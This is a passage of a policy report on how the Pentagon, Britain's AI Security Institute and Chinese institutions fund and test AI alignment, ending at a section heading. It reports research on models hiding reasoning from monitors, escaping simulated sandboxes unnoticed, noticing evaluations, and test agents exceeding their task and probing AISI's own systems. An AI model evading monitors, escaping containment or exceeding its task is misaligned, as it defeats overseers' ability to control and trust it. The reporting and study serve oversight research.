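Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It covers all military AI, including software bought from companies. The main parts of the ministry must each name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess risks throughout a system's life and send the most serious cases to a higher level for approval. Monitoring systems after they are fielded gives the ministry some chance of noticing a model whose behavior changes after testing. But JSP 936 prescribes no particular test for deception, and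 a model could also behave well for as long as it is monitored. Britain also buys too little AI to make an American developer do much research it would otherwise skip.

### How the Pentagon tests a frontier model

A lawsuit produced one of the few public descriptions of how the Pentagon evaluates a frontier model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Anthropic's Claude before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with model baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the evaluation.

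Excluding the supplier from testing is sensible because it stops a company from evaluating its own product. But these tests mainly measure how well a model does its job. To find hidden aims, testers would need to study the model's internals or compare its behavior in obvious tests with its behavior in tests disguised as real work.

### How the talks with Anthropic failed

In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's ran for two years. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

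Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

In the fall of 2025, while discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

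Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also thought existing law didn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He wrote that Anthropic based the limits on how the models behave and fail, and that it wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

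Pentagon officials held that the law and the chain of command should determine how the military fights. According to Claims Journal, Emil Michael said the department needed software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a vendor creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

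This argument is strong if a commander would have to ask a company's permission during a battle. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if the limits allow exceptions, someone has to grant them, and the Pentagon reasonably objected to leaving that to a supplier.

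On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation is dated March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and said the two sides were "very close here".

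The Justice Department later described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports the department's position that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system.

### Two courts and two answers

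Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington because the Pentagon had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin noted that officials were meanwhile discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model for sensitive work. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

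The Washington court refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interference with military supplies during an active conflict. On September 25 they upheld the designation, two to one. The D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) says that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that Anthropic lost the work for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

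Some of that evidence is weaker than it sounds. The California ruling describes one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. According to the ruling, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the overseas operation.

The wording of the laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law at issue in California concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law at issue in Washington covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson still dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

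Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling, which Anthropic won under one law, was still in effect after the September decision, but the company remained excluded under the other law.

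Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models by mid-June (Fortune, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Michael put the figure for classified work at about 90% and expected to finish that month. He said that military users of Maven, an intelligence and targeting system from the software company Palantir, preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of any dispute with the supplier.

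### What other developers may learn

Developers can draw different lessons from the two rulings. If Judge Lin is right about the government's motive, it punished Anthropic mainly for arguing in public, and a quieter company might keep similar safeguards. If the appeals court is right, the refusal itself was enough. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, warns that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Either way, the Pentagon had other suppliers ready, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break, so a developer that insists on safeguards should expect to lose the work to competitors.

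However, the Pentagon's victory in September needn't reduce the share of resources that any developer devotes to alignment, because limits on use are separate from alignment research. A contract that forbids autonomous weapons doesn't make a model more likely to follow its operators' intentions, and a company could accept every lawful use of its models while devoting half its compute to alignment.

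It could still do some indirect damage. The appeals court relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, and developers use similar training to shape a model's values and conduct. A cautious supplier might leave such training out of its government models, including parts that make them safer. Amodei also based his refusal on what Anthropic had learned about Claude's faults. The record doesn't show that the Pentagon punished him for disclosing them, but another company might look less closely for faults that could lose it a contract, or might not disclose the ones it finds.

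The government's own arguments would support much more alignment research. Michael's memorandum warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a black box. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Changing suppliers did not make AI models easier to understand, and if Claude is no riskier than other models, those worries apply equally to the ones that replaced it.

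### Money, access and exclusion

The contracts themselves are tiny beside the developers' income. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, run rate, reports a figure that projects recent sales over a full year. If the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million over two years:

$200 million ÷ 2 = $100 million a year

$100 million ÷ $81 billion = about 0.12% of annual revenue

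At that rate Anthropic takes in more than the contract's ceiling in a day. A run rate can exaggerate a year's sales when growth slows, but using actual revenue changes little. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a total that corresponds to the first half of 2026, and six months of the contract would have been 0.3% of it. The contract was somewhat more important when the dispute began, at about 1.1% of the $9 billion run rate that Sacra's *Anthropic* gives for the end of 2025. It was an even smaller share of revenue for Google, whose parent company earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year. xAI had much less revenue, so it had more reason to care about the money.

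The Pentagon could still fund useful alignment research by setting aside some of its contract money. If all four developers had to spend a tenth of their maximum payments on alignment, the total would be $40 million a year, which is probably more than the federal government spends on it now. But the companies are so large that this wouldn't noticeably change the share of their spending that goes to alignment.

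Besides payment, classified work can bring a developer influence with officials and a reputation that attracts other government customers. But it has limited value for learning about alignment. Anthropic, for example, couldn't see what the military asked Claude or how Claude answered. A contract that let cleared researchers study those exchanges would help them more than a modest increase in payment.

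Exclusion is much more powerful because it also affects companies that do business with the government. Anthropic told the California court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most it could earn in a year from its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

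Government purchasing therefore influences developers mainly through the threat of exclusion. Anthropic didn't give in to the threat, and its revenue grew about ninefold during the dispute, although the California injunction limited the damage. A developer that relied on government work or had falling commercial sales would find it much harder to refuse.

The Pentagon could use the same threat to demand alignment research, and having several suppliers makes the threat more credible. But if every frontier model failed a serious test for hidden aims, officials would have to give up the best AI or waive the rule, and in a security race they would almost certainly waive it. Requiring evidence instead of a perfect score would be more realistic. The Pentagon could require each supplier to give cleared testers its training records and the results of its own searches for deception, and cancel the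 contract if the supplier refused or concealed something. It could enforce this requirement even if no company had yet solved the problem of hidden aims.

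## Britain's AI Security Institute and other public funders

As a customer, the British government has little influence over AI developers, but it employs its own researchers and gives grants to others. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). That makes Britain a useful test of whether a government that treats AI as a national security issue will neglect alignment.

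### What changed with the name

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. When it opened that November, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek. These included social harms such as bias as well as the loss of human control.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and work with the defense ministry's laboratory. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said its work "won't change".

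All the examples in Britain's announcement were about misuse. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). When the United States renamed its institute CAISI that June, the commerce secretary's examples didn't include loss of control. So the two governments adopted similar language within four months but gave their institutes noticeably different instructions about alignment.

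AI Now, a research group critical of the technology industry, took the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of AI. AISI has since published little that supports this interpretation, but its work with the laboratory could well be secret.

AISI continued some research on society after its renaming. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists human influence and autonomous behavior among the subjects of AISI's testing, alongside cyber security, biology and chemistry. AISI also published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. Its alignment work clearly grew. The alignment team published its research agenda in May 2025, three months after the renaming, and a grant program followed that summer. AISI had probably begun planning both before February, so the renaming doesn't explain them, though it didn't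 stop them either.

AISI had a little over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By the spring of 2026 it had more than 100 and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. These totals cover work on both misuse and alignment.

DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". That is a 9% cut before inflation. In October 2026 the chancellor announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise by two-thirds, to £100 million a year.

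The same announcement had more money for defending against attacks and disease:

| Purpose | New money (£ million) |
|---|---|
| AI for biosecurity | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | 70 |
| AI for cyber defense | 60 |

AISI gets 29% of this £415 million. Alignment must get less than that, since AISI also tests for misuse. National-security framing may therefore have increased the amount Britain spends on alignment while reducing the share of its AI-risk spending that goes to alignment.

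### How the institute pays for alignment

AISI's main grant program, the Alignment Project, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. AISI can also offer recipients computing power and regular advice from its alignment researchers. It invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, which few AI companies would fund.

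Some of this money came from the Canadian and Australian institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Governments therefore paid at most £21.4 million, and probably much less. Even so, the fund is entirely for alignment and is worth about three times CAISI's annual budget.

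Britain's funding for alignment research may be hard to sustain. When the government announced the first grants in February 2026, to researchers in eight countries, it was planning a second round. By August, AISI had said on its website that a similar program was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Universities that hired alignment researchers with the first grants can't count on another.

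AISI also employs its own alignment researchers. One problem they study is how a person could check whether a model is honest when it knows more than the person does. A possible method is debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. The researchers try to identify the conditions under which honesty would be the winning strategy, then turn the gaps in their argument that it would win into problems that mathematicians and experimenters can work on separately.

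If AISI provided half of the £27 million from its own budget over two years, the grants alone would take about 11% of a £60 million annual budget, compared with the 6% of research compute that Anthropic used for safety. But AISI doesn't have to develop or sell models, so its alignment share ought to be higher than a developer's. That share is therefore weak evidence of how a state would divide the budget of a project that was also trying to build AGI.

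### What its researchers found in 2026

In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, examined whether people can still catch AI agents misbehaving. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. The AISI team tracked how well this could work while testing new models before their release. The Chinese news site ifeng reports the main results:

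- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems without writing down any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems worth about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning would miss thinking of this kind.
- Recent models were better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to. They struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and the test didn't show how often models do it without instructions.
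- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 made to get out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A newer model, code-named Derwent, scored 32% on the same measure, so the rate hasn't risen steadily.

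In 96% of the runs in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, so AISI's tests have the same weakness as the Pentagon's.

The study counts as alignment research, though it doesn't make any model better behaved. It also follows up a forecast from May, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which used 25 expert interviews, a literature review and AISI's own analysis to assess how oversight would change. By December, some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the team had anticipated. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported similar declines in their own models. AISI compared competitors' models using the same tests, which no single developer is well placed to do.

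AISI's work on misuse has also revealed alignment failures. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the end of September. In a separate case, AISI had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

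A government that pays only for cyber testing may therefore still learn something about alignment if its testers investigate odd behavior and don't just record a score. But the August incident tied up several AISI teams for weeks and showed that a public institute can also lose control of the models it is testing.

### Safeguarded AI and other countries' institutes

Britain also funds alignment through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for risky research much as DARPA does. ARIA announced its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 with £59 million, about twice the Alignment Project's funding. The program aims to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, such as a power grid, and a precise statement of what must never happen there. The AI would have to prove that its plan met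 those conditions, and a simpler program would check the proof.

This avoids the problem of an AI that recognizes tests, because a valid proof holds whatever the AI's aims are. But the proof covers only what the mathematical model includes. A plan that kept a power grid stable could still involve deceiving the grid's operators if nobody had written a condition against deception. The approach therefore suits the control of machinery better than open-ended research or advice.

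If ARIA spread the £59 million over four years, the program would cost nearly £15 million a year, or 8% of the agency's £184 million budget for 2025/26. DSIT expects ARIA's budget to reach £400 million by 2029/30, so that share would fall below 4% unless the program grew too.

Other governments have committed smaller sums, usually for work that is broader than alignment:

- Canada set up its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, out of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. That is about 2%, and alignment gets only part of it.
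- Singapore gave S$50 million in 2022 to a university center that later became its AI safety institute. The center also works on privacy and other kinds of digital trust.
- The European Union's AI Office enforces rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 it sought outside help with assessing their risks, in contracts worth about €9 million. Loss of control was one of six subjects.
- Japan's institute, which opened in 2024, has concentrated on guidance for evaluating AI and testing it against attack.

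These funders can increase the amount of alignment research, but their budgets are far too small to noticeably change its share of the world's AI research labor.

### How much the British case shows

Britain has no frontier developer of its own. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company. A British official who approves an alignment grant therefore doesn't give up any lead over China, whereas the director of an American AGI project might have to. The British case is decent evidence that alignment work can grow under a national-security framing, but much weaker evidence about a security race, in which the same chips and researchers could be making the country's own models more capable.

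AISI's staff also influence what British leaders believe. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from AISI to a parliamentary committee. AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept. The first, which is close to a definition of alignment, is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham's own experts had briefed him, and because Britain had no national AGI project to protect, he could accept their warning at little political risk.

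Even so, Britain has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. When the government announced AISI's new name, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models at Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, more than three years of AISI's regular budget. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, has taken a senior job at Anthropic. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, calls this a clear conflict of interest.

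AISI also depends on companies for access to their unreleased models. Its agreements with the main developers are voluntary, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could offer later models for less time, or withhold them. Onwurah asked the government in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

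So far, AISI's dependence on the companies hasn't stopped it from publishing unflattering results. It published one about Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had let it test without safeguards. However, AISI didn't disclose who had made Derwent, so customers and legislators can't hold its developer to account.

A government that ran its own AGI project could order the project to give an institute like AISI full access. But the institute and the project would then answer to the same political leaders, who might prefer to keep a result like December's from the public.

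## China's state-linked AI safety institutions

Unlike Britain, China has several developers close to the AI frontier, and its government can influence all of them. That makes China a better case for judging how a state treats alignment when it also wants its own models to win. But Chinese officials publish much less about spending than British officials do, so most of the evidence comes from research papers, standards and official statements.

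### How the state directs AI research

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ministries and city governments have since set up laboratories, computing centers and investment funds to help carry it out, including a national AI fund that began in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Universities and public institutes still form the backbone of AI research in mainland China, while companies are more widely involved in American research, according to an index described in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026).

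Private companies nevertheless train most of China's best models. These companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), and the internet giants Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Some have state investors. DeepSeek began with money from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and in October it was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

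The Communist Party can guide these companies without owning them. Many have party committees, and according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, from Georgetown University's CSET, industry alliances have brokered agreements to bring party officials into private members' governance. Companies must also register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says developers choose what to compete on partly because of Beijing's policy focus and partly because of constraints on the industry. This is close to soft nationalization, and officials would have several ways to ask for more alignment research if they wanted it.

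### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, often gives both English words, as in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. An official who promises to spend more on AI *anquan* could mean research on deceptive models, protection against hackers, or censorship.

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in 2026. The dangers it lists include models that refuse to shut down, models that produce illegal content, and foreign governments cutting off China's supply of chips. Only the first is an alignment problem in the sense that worries most researchers.

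The most detailed rules cover content control. In 2024 TC260 listed 31 risks that chatbot developers should test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that key parts of the state's approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and that the party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists.

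A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre because its developer trained it to is aligned in the narrow sense that it does what the developer intended. Developers use much the same methods to train models to refuse to help with a bomb. But passing the censors' test is no evidence that a model would accept correction or report honestly on its own work. If a developer counted all of its content training as alignment research, its alignment share could look high even if nobody there was studying loss of control.

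"Safety" also commonly means reliability. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports on a state-led benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Customers care about both, so companies would probably do much of this work without state direction.

### Bodies that coordinate, test and write standards

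The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the country's counterpart to the British and American institutes, but it employs few researchers of its own, if any. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that CnAISDA's Chinese name calls it a network rather than an association. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its members include most of the institutions described below. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates its founding to June 2025, but DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) had already described it that February, just before a summit in Paris.

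CnAISDA's leaders include the policy scholar Xue Lan and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi. MIRI says all three have voiced concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. They have the standing to raise the subject with officials, but the association has no public budget for research. In July 2025 it hosted the first main-stage session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call CnAISDA's creation a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China, though they expect domestic obstacles and tension with other countries to affect what it can do.

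The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a long-established institute under the industry ministry. It writes policy reports, runs an industry alliance and tests AI models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for its first safety tests of 2026. Developers that expect to do badly could presumably choose not to register.

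CAICT's alliance also obtained safety commitments from 17 companies, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). But the research firm SemiAnalysis found safety results for only 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the models had results by the day of release. Many of the 857 came out before the commitments, and companies may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't check whether most of these models received any safety testing.

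TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the group's chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, and that one vice-chair comes from a research institute of the police ministry. Zhou therefore has the most influence over China's AI safety standards, and his laboratory studies alignment, but some of his colleagues have other reasons to care about *anquan*. The newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes TC260's plans for eight standards on AI agents. The plans mostly concern near-term faults, such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, but they also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

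### Bodies that do technical research

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published more work on frontier AI safety than any other institution in this group. It opened in 2020 with backing from the Shanghai government. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) describes its main purpose as supporting the AI industry and making technical breakthroughs, with no stated focus on safety. The laboratory builds tests for other developers' models and trains its own, so its researchers can try alignment methods on a large model without asking a company for access. This comparison is meant to predict what share of its resources a state AI project would give to alignment. The laboratory is a small version of such a project because it both trains and tests models, but it doesn't publish how it divides its computing power between the two.

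The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a nonprofit that the science ministry and the city of Beijing helped set up in 2018. It trained some of China's first very large language models. In March 2024 it hosted a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

Zeng Yi leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened in 2024 with support from the city government. In 2023 he warned the United Nations Security Council that AI could eventually threaten humanity with extinction. The institute's work includes a system for comparing jailbreaks and defenses, and more philosophical research on how people and AI might adapt to each other's values. The institute appears to be much smaller than the other two.

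Universities do most of the remaining research, partly with grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which spends more than 30 billion yuan a year on all of basic science. In late 2023, the foundation invited proposals for research on generative AI, including the alignment of models' values, but the grants were small. The foundation doesn't appear to publish its total spending on alignment.

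Some of the university work is clearly relevant to loss of control. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Ji and colleagues at Peking University, won a best-paper award at a leading language conference in 2025. The researchers trained models to behave in a new way, then trained them a little on other data, and found that the models quickly reverted toward their original behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more initial training. This suggests that a short final round of training may not be enough to fix a model's aims, a result that a company could not easily sell.

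| Institution | Started | Main backers | Main work | Technical alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | 2025 | Tsinghua and other members | Coordination, contact with foreign institutes | Only by its members |
| CAICT | 1957, under another name | Industry ministry | Testing, policy reports | Little |
| TC260 | 2002 | Standards agency, internet regulator | Standards | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai government | Models, testing, safety research | A good deal |
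| BAAI | 2018 | Beijing government, science ministry | Models, research, conferences | Some |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 2024 | Beijing government | Safety and governance research | Some, often on jailbreaks |

None of these institutions appears to publish how many people it employs on alignment or how much it pays them.

### Two results from Shanghai

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's chief executive, calls it the first comprehensive one in China. Under the framework, a developer identifies a possible catastrophe and the capabilities a model would need to cause it. The developer then sets two limits. Crossing the "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger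 safeguards, and crossing the "red line" means the developer should stop training or using the model until the risk is lower.

The laboratory used the method to test about 20 Chinese and Western models in seven areas, including self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception. It found that no model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and a few reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. According to the newsletter Import AI, the findings were similar to those of Western laboratories.

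This is real research into whether models do what people intend. Its main weakness, which British and American tests share, is that a model may recognize when it is being tested for deception. The models tested are also more than a year old. The framework is voluntary, so the laboratory can recommend that DeepSeek or Alibaba stop at a red line but can't force them to.

In July 2025, the laboratory also released a model, SafeWork-R1. Its researchers started with an open model from Alibaba that handles text and images. They trained it on examples of careful reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, with separate programs scoring its answers for safety, values and factual accuracy. They wanted the model to reason about whether an answer was safe instead of just memorizing what to refuse. SafeWork-R1 scored an average of 46.5% higher than the original model on safety benchmarks, and the researchers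 reported no loss of general ability.

If the result holds, it weakens the common assumption that a developer has to give up performance for safety, which would make a higher alignment share easier to accept. But the benchmarks mostly cover harmful requests and bad values, and the model may have learned only to score well with its automated graders. The experiment is alignment research, though it's closer to the kind customers already pay for than to the search for hidden aims in models.

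The laboratory explains both projects with its "AI-45° Law", which holds that progress should follow the diagonal on a chart of capability against safety, so that neither gets far ahead. This is the closest that any of these institutions has come to publishing an alignment-share policy. If the diagonal meant equal effort, half of all research labor would go to safety. But the axes have no common unit, so a director could claim to be on the diagonal at almost any level of spending.

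### Counting papers and money

The usual figures for Chinese safety research come from Concordia, which keeps a database of technical papers on frontier AI safety. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months and named 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives later figures of around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. By then Concordia counted 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had helped write about one paper in ten.

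Output has therefore almost quadrupled in two years, but the two later figures are for single months, and researchers tend to finish papers just before conference deadlines. "Frontier AI safety" is also wider than alignment, because it includes misuse in biology and chemistry. Concordia co-wrote the Shanghai framework, so it isn't a detached observer, although it has no obvious reason to miscount papers.

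A bigger difficulty is that a count of papers can't be reliably converted into labor. At 57 a month, China would produce 684 papers a year. Writing them would take about 340 full-time researchers if each paper took half a year of one person's time, but almost 1,400 if each took two years. AI systems now do part of the work, so the number of papers could keep rising without any increase in staff. Calculating alignment's share of AI research labor would also require a figure for China's total, which nobody has. If all AI research in China had also quadrupled since 2024, that share would not have changed.

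Funding is even harder to trace. According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but no one has separated out the share for AI safety. Foreign charities helped pay for Britain's alignment grants, but to fund work in China they need either a registered office there or a Chinese partner whose bank account the money passes through.

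Private donors fund little alignment research in China, so it depends mainly on universities, state institutes and companies. A change in central government policy could therefore expand it quickly or end it, and no other funders are ready to replace lost support.

Companies may do more than the papers show. Inferential Gap's *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* reports that Z.AI has made a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" and released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. If Z.AI is paying the full amount and the work is really interpretability, the bet is many times what the American and British governments together spend on alignment. Recent issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* cover a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's attempts to stop AI agents from exploiting flaws in how they are scored. These are good signs, but they can't be converted into a share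 either, because no Chinese developer has published a figure like Anthropic's 6%.

Chinese researchers also draw heavily on foreign work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes presentations in China that credited research by METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Britain's AISI as earlier work or inspiration. If Western governments classified such research, China's alignment researchers would lose some of their best material, and the Chinese government would have to spend more to get the same results.

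### What official documents promise

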